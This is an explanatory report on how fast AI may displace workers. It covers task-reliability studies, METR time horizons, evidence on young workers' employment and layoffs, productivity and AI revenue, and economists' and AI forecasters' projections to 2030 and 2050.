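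People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer as it was, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, 50% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

On average, success fell by only six to seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. In half of the 22 groups of occupations, including law and healthcare, length made no clear difference. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

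Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most of these tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time, and better than an average employee 78% to 91% of the time. Near-perfect results at the average worker's level might take until 2035. If an employer needs ten tasks done each day, all ten would meet the minimum standard on only 28% of days at an 88% success rate, and on 74% of days at 97%.

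The researchers call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Calling it that now looks overconfident, because the newest model in their study dates from August 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If similar gains reach ordinary office tasks, reliability could rise faster than they project.

In another respect, the study probably overstates how well AI would do at work. Each task came with all the information needed to do it, whereas an employee often has to find that information in old files or ask a colleague for it. Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit* that the success rates don't mean employers can or should automate the same share of tasks today.

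The format may also partly explain why the relationship with task length was so flat. The descriptions ran to about 150 words and the answers to no more than 700. Some of the tasks supposedly take a person days, but tasks that fit this format may not contain the long chains of dependent steps that agents fail to complete in METR's tests. The researchers found that errors in the reported task lengths could explain the difference from METR's results only if the typical error were implausibly large, at 5.5-fold, but this check does not address the effect of the format. The rising tide is therefore well supported for short written work but less so for long projects.

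### Why the same progress looks both explosive and modest

The study's data give two measures of the same progress that seem to contradict each other. Failure rates take more than two years to halve, but the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's latest estimate.

The cause is the flat curve. Mertens and colleagues fit the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀ T

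where p is the chance of success, T is the time a person needs, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is the slope. They find a slope of −0.27. When they fit the same formula to METR's data on software and research tasks, they get −1.08, four times as steep.

If a model's success rate falls gently as tasks get longer, a small improvement at every task length greatly increases the length at which it succeeds 60% of the time. That length hardly changes if the success rate falls steeply. The table shows the effect calculated from the two slopes for a model that starts at 60% success.

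| | FutureTech's slope (−0.27) | METR's data (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on tasks twice as long | 58% | 52% |
| Growth in task length at 60% success if the success rate on the original tasks rises to 70% | 43-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Success rate on the original tasks after a year in which task length doubles every 2.7 months | 68% | 86% |

In FutureTech's data, a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate doubles the task length. An error of one point in the measured success rate would change the task length by about 40%, so the doubling time is sensitive to small measurement errors. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the success rate for this reason. They also note that when the success rate barely varies with task length, the doubling time could be very short with almost no extra automation.

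For an employer with a fixed set of tasks, success rates are more useful than time horizons. The employer wants to know how often AI will get this month's reports right, and a rise from 60% to 68% in a year is helpful but seldom a reason to close a department. Time horizons are more informative in fields like software, where success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so a longer horizon means that AI can do projects it used to fail.

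### How widely are the thresholds spread?

A smooth rise in capability can still cause an abrupt loss of jobs if many jobs become replaceable at about the same level. Call the time horizon at which an employer could replace the worker the job's threshold. If horizons double every D months, the time between the first job crossing its threshold and the last is

months = D × log₂(highest threshold / lowest threshold)

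If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI takes 40 months to cross job thresholds ranging from one hour to 1,024 hours, a span of ten doublings. If jobs are spread evenly across those doublings, AI crosses the thresholds for 30% of jobs a year. If the thresholds all lie between 20 and 80 hours, they span only two doublings, and AI crosses them in eight months. A government watching employment would see nothing unusual until AI could complete 20-hour tasks.

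METR's results suggest that the thresholds for different jobs are widely spread across the economy. At a four-month doubling time, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software tasks and operating a computer by sight is equivalent to about two years. A thousandfold difference between fields, which METR's expectations allow for, would be about ten doublings, or 40 months at the same rate. Within a single occupation, though, thousands of people may do nearly the same tasks with the same software, so the thresholds for their jobs could be close together.

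The O-ring argument gives another reason to expect job losses to bunch together. Suppose the thresholds for individual tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings, each job is a random set of ten such tasks, and an employer can replace the worker only when AI can do all ten. This simple model is not from Gans and Goldfarb, but it follows their logic about the last task.

| Months since the first task | Share of tasks AI can do | Share of jobs in which AI can do every task |
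|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 75% | 6% |
| 36 | 90% | 35% |
| 38 | 95% | 60% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

AI takes over tasks at a constant rate, but about 90% of the jobs become replaceable in the last eight months. If employers could instead share the remaining tasks among fewer people, and demand did not grow, staffing could fall steadily from the start.

Job losses would be more spread out than the model implies, because tasks within a job tend to resemble one another, so some jobs would become fully replaceable much earlier than others. Many jobs also include physical or personal work that AI may not be able to do for a long time. But the table shows why a long period of rising exposure with few job losses can't by itself rule out a sudden change later.

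### How long would employers take?

When AI can do a job, the employer still has to decide to use it. Delays make job losses gradual only if some employers wait longer than others. Suppose AI becomes able to do a group of jobs over a period of eight months. If every employer then waits exactly five years, the losses still occur over eight months, starting five years later. If some employers wait one year and others six, the losses spread over 68 months.

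Liability is one reason to expect such differences. A firm that uses AI usually remains responsible to its customers for the AI's mistakes. Suppose automating a task saves $50 each time, and an uncaught error costs $1,000. The firm breaks even at a failure rate of 5%. If the error costs $50,000, it breaks even at 0.1%. At the pace Mertens and colleagues found, getting from 5% to 0.1% would take 12 to 16 years. That is a long extrapolation from a short period, but it suggests that AI might take over high-stakes work much later than routine work, even if it seems equally good at both.

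Cost can also slow adoption. Mertens and colleagues mention the "last-mile" expense of fitting AI to a particular firm, which burdens small businesses most. Regulation can cause further delay by restricting what data a system may use or requiring a qualified person to approve the result. These obstacles vary by country and industry, so they are likely to spread job losses out over time.

Reorganisation may take longest. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators, once more than half of its workforce, with a technology that dated from the 1880s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on how operators connected calls, so AT&T had to change far more than its switchboards.

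In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Patel (2025) dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that aren't yet good enough. Patel argues that firms would find capable agents easier to bring in than new employees, because an agent could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm could copy an agent that worked well instead of risking a bad hire. Patel thought then that AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, but has since come to expect faster progress.

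Some evidence suggests that AI's limited ability is still the main obstacle. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on nearly 5,000 simulated work requests in nine occupations. The agent usually followed the right overall procedure, but only about 60% of its individual software actions were correct. An employer could sensibly have declined to use it because of the quality of its work. But the researchers also found that AI could do more than people were using it for, although their records of use come from older chatbots.

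Patel's argument is most convincing about reorganisation. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors, but every firm already knows how to give work to a new colleague, so an agent that could fill that role would require few other changes. The argument is weaker on liability and regulation. If the law requires a doctor's signature, a hospital needs a doctor however capable its software is. More capable agents would therefore shorten the delays most in lightly regulated office work where mistakes do little harm. Those jobs are also the most likely to have thresholds close together.

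The speed of adoption could greatly affect total employment. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6%, because existing businesses need time to expand and new ones need time to reach customers. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. The model covers only one gain, however. If gains arrived every year or two, each dip could begin before the last had ended.

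## What do employment and economic data show so far?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but total employment has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of the hiring slowdown AI caused. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers'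 employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

The often-quoted 16% figure comes from the November 2025 version of the study, which adjusted for changes that affected all of a firm's staff. The new 19% figure has no such adjustment, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the gap has grown. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The adjusted results still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

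Employers made the change mostly by hiring less. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The gap is probably smaller in the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell only 2.2 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better in the survey. ADP's clients are larger than average, so some young people may have found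 work at firms outside the sample. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may also explain part of the difference.

Government records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. These records cover many more employers than ADP's, but they identify workers' industries and not their occupations, so a bank's programmers and security guards are treated as equally exposed.

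### Is AI the cause?

Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it. Employers may have held back because of what they expected AI to do, but the timing also suggests that something besides AI reduced hiring at about the same time.

The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes young workers' difficulties to the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in four decades. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen disputed this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and their August revision strengthens their case. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed jobs is still 18 points, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity relies on pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries,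 so it may miss the effect of high rates on software firms. Tucker separately estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment.

The pandemic is harder to dismiss as a cause of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. These occupations boomed in 2020, when people could do much of the work from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in them rose 13 points above its earlier level and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and were complete by November 2022. The pandemic could explain the other 17 or so only if firms that had hired too many people then cut back too far.

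Remote work may also play a part, because managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler that uses online professional profiles and job advertisements. In that study, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and hiring, but the link remains after the same adjustment in the ADP data. Remote workers seem to be in a weaker position generally. According to Gallup, 25% of people out of work because of a layoff had worked fully remotely, compared with 13% of current employees.

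Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Whether this adjustment is right depends on why graduate jobs are doing badly. Language models are good at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. These explanations are hard to separate with the available data because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

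The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly takes over tasks, but not in those where it mostly assists. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this difference. AI has therefore probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but it could account for anywhere from a small part of the gap to most of it.

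### Graduates, office jobs and layoffs

Unemployment figures show much less. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons.

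Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. Including them raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence of higher unemployment where more jobs can be done remotely.

Other studies of unemployment have similar results. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that unemployment is rising among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than among those in the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found no clear link between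 AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

A much larger estimate came in November from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there are about 31.9 million such jobs instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 "missing" jobs are ones that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued.

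According to the report, higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs would fall by about 1.1 million. The fall of 700,000 is a firmer figure because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it doesn't identify a cause either.

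Few employed Americans say they have lost a job to AI. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, surveyed 1,250 of them around the start of August. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Dixon notes that the sample excluded people without jobs and that people can't be sure why they lost a job.

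Companies' own explanations for layoffs suggest a far smaller number. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that a Goldman Sachs analyst counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily dismiss well over a million. The October figure was only about 1,200. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, contrasts the total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, though few laid-off customer service workers will have taken those jobs.

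About 160 million Americans work, so 3% would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Both figures are unreliable. Workers may blame AI for ordinary dismissals, and companies may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway or avoid mentioning it when it was the reason. In surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their firm's headcount within a year, but only 14% in 2026 reported that it had.

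### How can all of these results be true?

Employment can fall substantially without layoffs if employers don't replace everyone who leaves. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, 30% of whom leave each year, and employers normally hire 300 replacements. If employers hire only 240 a year, 869 young workers remain after three years. Employment is 13% lower, but nobody has been dismissed. Dixon's question would not detect any of this decline, since people who were never hired have not lost a job.

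The same example explains why the rate of hiring in Tucker's results had largely recovered by early 2025. Hiring 240 people into a workforce of 1,000 is a rate of 24%. Once the workforce has shrunk to 869, the same 240 hires are a rate of 28%. The rate recovers even though employers are still hiring 60 fewer people a year than before.

A relative decline can also be much larger than the overall loss of jobs. For example, 100 young people might be in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have become junior programmers become electricians instead, the numbers are 90 and 110. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18% lower than in other jobs, although everyone is still working. The ADP figures partly fit this pattern. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline. Young workers still did badly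 compared with older ones, whose employment grew in every age group.

This helps reconcile the ADP study with Fairlie and Wu's. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is missing from employment in exposed occupations, yet doesn't count as unemployed. One who returns to university leaves the group that Fairlie and Wu study. The studies also cover different people, since many of the young workers in the ADP study don't have degrees.

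The unemployment rate can fall when people leave the labour force. If 8 out of 100 people in the labour force are unemployed and two of them stop looking for work, the rate drops from 8% to 6.1%. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure would still count those two if they said they wanted a job. In studies that compare unemployment by occupation, graduates who have never worked don't appear in any exposed group, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job.

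Other sectors have hired more since 2023, so total employment can grow even if white-collar employment shrinks. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of employed adults said that AI now does at least one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Contractors could lose business this way without any layoffs, though the survey doesn't show whether the colleagues were given other work.

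Together, the results fit a job market in which employers hire and dismiss few people, rather than one with large job losses across the economy, which would have appeared in at least some of the unemployment data by now.

### What was behind the reports of early November?

In early November 2026, several outlets reported growing signs that AI was reducing employment. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, traces the story to the *Financial Times*, which drew on a social media post by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian about productivity in industries that use AI heavily, and on an apparent Goldman Sachs note that began circulating a day later. The note linked AI exposure to unemployment in professional industries outside technology, such as finance, telecoms and administrative services.

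Neither has a comparison group that could isolate AI's effect. Goldman had already written in August that the effects on hiring were "clearly visible" but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. The new claim was that they had spread beyond technology. That may be true, but industries exposed to AI also share other traits, including heavy hiring during the pandemic. By mid-November, Lichtenberg (2026) was reporting in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that large-scale layoffs had not happened.

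More substantial evidence came later that month from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), which combines the text of 34.8 million job advertisements from American public companies with records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 AI models. The study measures a company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with their weekly use. At companies one standard deviation more exposed (a typical difference between companies), job advertisements grew 2.1% less over the next six months and 3.2% less over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The reductions were mostly in junior roles.

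However, share prices reflect what investors believe. If investors think agents will let customers write their own software, a software company's shares may fall as agent use rises, and the company may stop hiring because its prospects look worse, even though no agent has taken over its employees' work. Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since firms don't fill all of them.

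Tsyvinski's results also make it harder to attribute the ADP findings to AI. General AI use, including chatbots, had no significant relationship with job advertisements once the study accounted for agents. But the gap in the ADP data opened in 2023, well before agents became useful. If only agents reduce hiring, something else must have caused much of the early decline, and AI's effect may have started recently. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues more bluntly that until December 2025, AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs companies were cutting.

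### Productivity and revenue

If AI is replacing workers, output per hour should rise. Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) has increased from 2.2% to 5.0% a year since 2022. Over almost four years, the extra 2.8 points add up to about 11%. These industries have about 15% of American jobs, so if their output per worker were average, the speedup would add about 0.4 points a year to national productivity growth, which is small enough to miss easily in national figures.

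Productivity can rise because workers produce more or because fewer workers produce the same amount. For example, an industry that keeps its output steady with 10% fewer hours shows an 11% productivity gain. The *Financial Times* made a similar point about these figures, according to Wilkins. Growth measured from 2022 also looks fast because that was a poor year for American productivity.

Earlier data suggest that productivity and employment rose together. In an analysis published by interest.co.nz, American industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI gained 10% in productivity, 3.9% in jobs and 4.8% in wages in 2024, relative to comparable industries in the same state. These data predate capable agents, and the link may exist because fast-growing industries had more money to spend on AI. SIEPR describes the evidence on individual workers' productivity as mixed but generally positive.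 Wilkins also cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace software company, according to which people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more a day working than those who don't, though this may be because busy people are more likely to use it.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $47 billion in May 2026. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI were on course for combined annualised revenue of $200 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May. Customers therefore pay well above that cost, which is good evidence that they find the models useful.

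AI revenue is a poor measure of job losses because it doesn't show what customers would have bought instead. $200 billion would pay two million workers $100,000 each for a year. The same amount spent on AI could replace twenty million workers if AI did their work for a tenth of the price, or nobody if customers used it only for work they would never have paid a person to do. Losses close to twenty million would be obvious in employment statistics, so much of the spending must be going to extra work, help for existing staff or replacing other purchases.

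Slower revenue growth wouldn't prove that jobs were safe, either. If competition cut the price of AI by 90%, firms could use five times as much of it and AI companies' revenue would still halve. Revenue still affects jobs indirectly because it pays for the chips and research behind the next models.

### How large an effect could the data detect, and how soon?

A study that finds no significant effect may just be too imprecise to detect one. An estimate with a standard error of s will usually fall within about 2s of the true value, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8s. The table applies this to the gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations, using standard errors and confidence intervals from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

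| Data | Margin of error | Gap with an 80% chance of detection | Latest data used in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | ±7 points | 10 points | June 2026 |
| ADP, adjusted for education | ±10 points | 15 points | June 2026 |
| American Community Survey | ±3 points | 5 points | 2024 |

The most precise source is also the most out of date. Its margin of error reflects only chance variation in who was surveyed. Without the Census Bureau's weights, the estimated gap rises from 2.2 points to 4.7.

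The ADP study could easily miss a fall in older workers' employment that amounts to more jobs than the shortfall among young workers. Its estimate for 35- to 40-year-olds is almost exactly zero, but with a margin of error of about six points either way. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, so their 19% shortfall in exposed occupations amounts to roughly 1% of all jobs. If half of all older workers are in exposed occupations, a fall of only 3% there would amount to slightly more jobs than that.

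Unemployment among new graduates is also hard to measure precisely. If a survey reached 2,000 of them each summer and 8% were normally unemployed, the margin of error for a comparison with the average of four earlier summers would be about 1.3 points. A rise to 9% would be within that margin, while a rise to 10% would probably be detectable. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in graduates' prospects, but weaker evidence against a modest decline.

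Gradual changes in employment take a long time to detect. The 18-point gap in the ADP data developed over 43 months, an average of 0.4 points a month. At that pace, a change would take about 17 months to exceed the seven-point margin of error. Publishing the August study took another two months, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the main results monthly. In those 19 months, agents' time horizons would grow almost fortyfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If the education-adjusted estimate is correct, the gap is growing half as fast and the margin of error is wider, so detection would take about four years. Tucker's government records have a longer delay, since a paper available in May 2026 used data that ended in mid-2025.

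Sudden layoffs would be visible much sooner. If employers dismissed 1% of American workers in a month and most of them looked for new jobs, the next monthly report would show the unemployment rate rising by nearly a percentage point, several times its usual monthly margin of error. Economists would need much longer to work out whether AI was responsible, especially if the layoffs came during a recession.

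## When do forecasters and economists expect large effects?

The typical economist expects AI to reduce employment slowly, even if it becomes extremely capable by 2030. Some AI forecasters expect systems that could do all office work as early as 2027. Both could be right, because economists mostly predict what will happen to jobs, while AI forecasters mostly predict what AI will be able to do. But hardly anyone has been able to test the economists' predictions yet, and AI forecasters have moved their dates by years within months.

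### What economists expect

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the nearly 4,900 experts invited completed it, and just two of the 69 economists were among the famous ones the researchers had hoped to include.

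Respondents gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
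| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis that drive anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

The slow scenario's forecast for software already looks cautious. The METR update by Kinniment and colleagues put the best 50% time horizon at about a work-week in November 2026. On a METR curve with the slope used earlier (β = 0.6), a model with that horizon would complete about 80% of one-day tasks, while the slow scenario has AI completing only half by 2030. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and robots are further behind, so the slow scenario could still be the best match. But economists might give it a probability below 39% if they answered today.

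They also forecast the economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the median economist's answers.

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
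| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The paper's text gives participation in 2030 under rapid progress as 59.3%, but its chart and the summary post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give 59.1%. The abstract's figure of around 4% growth by 2050 under rapid progress is for experts in general. AI experts, the paper's term for the company and policy experts combined, expected 5.3%, and superforecasters expected 4.0%. The groups were closer on participation in 2050, with AI experts expecting 54%, superforecasters 54.6% and the public 57.7%. Superforecasters expected the richest 10% to hold only 75% of wealth by 2050.

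Even under rapid progress, the economists' median forecasts for growth, labour force participation and wealth inequality have precedents. Annual participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest 10% last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. Economists mostly justified their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

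The often-quoted figure of 10 million lost jobs compares economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress. They expect labour force participation to be 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress, a scenario they gave a one-in-seven chance. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which the paper rounds down to 10 million. This figure leaves out people who stay in the labour force without finding work. Adding the extra unemployment that economists expect under rapid progress brings the total to about 12 million.

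The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Under rapid progress, their typical 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that scenario, about 14% of the probability was below 45%. At 45% participation, about 46 million fewer Americans would be working or looking for work than at today's rate. Since rapid progress has a 14% chance, the overall chance of a drop at least that large is roughly 2%, and governments prepare for disasters less likely than that.

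Economists expect white-collar workers' share of the labour force, now 20.4%, to stay at 20% to 21% even if AI outperforms every paralegal and clerk. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario. Superforecasters expected the share to shrink to 16%. The economists expect the blue-collar share to fall from about 13% to 8% by 2050.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread:

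total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The first part reflects doubt about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI progress. The second reflects doubt about how much AI will progress. The researchers then split each part into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts and the disagreement between economists. For this analysis they combined the slow and moderate scenarios. The results for participation were:

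| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy is dozens of times larger than disagreement about AI progress, which contradicts Cunningham. Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement.

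The pace of AI progress looks unimportant here because economists expect even very capable AI to have modest effects. Rapid progress has a 14% chance and would lower participation in 2030 by about two points, so the variance between scenarios is roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 2², or 0.5. That is only 3% of the total variance of about 16. If economists thought rapid progress would cut participation in 2050 by 20 points, the same calculation would give 48, more than all the variance within the scenarios.

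The method also counts some other disagreements as economic ones. Two economists with different views on immigration or retirement will give different forecasts for the same scenario, even if they agree about AI. And because the scenarios end in 2030, an economist who expects extremely capable AI in 2033 and another who expects it in 2060 might both choose "slow" but give very different forecasts for 2050. The results for 2030 avoid this second problem and still support the same conclusion. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have imagined different capabilities for the same scenario, though their written explanations suggest that most imagined similar ones.

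If economists raised their probability of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50%, to match the most bullish AI forecasters, their forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to 56.9%, or by about 4 million people. This estimate treats the medians as averages. In February 2026, members of a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. Faster AI progress alone may therefore not change many economists' minds until it shows up in employment.

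The economists' forecasts for rapid progress deserve less weight than their overall forecasts, because history is a weaker guide to that scenario. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts when AI will reach particular levels of ability. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which, during 2027, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but its medians, the dates by which it thought these events as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

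The project's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed their median forecasts.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
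| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 (implied) | By the end of 2027 (implied) | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. The model projects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more research. The model uses it to estimate how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person, and assumes that coding is fully automated once AI can complete tasks of a certain length 80% of the time.

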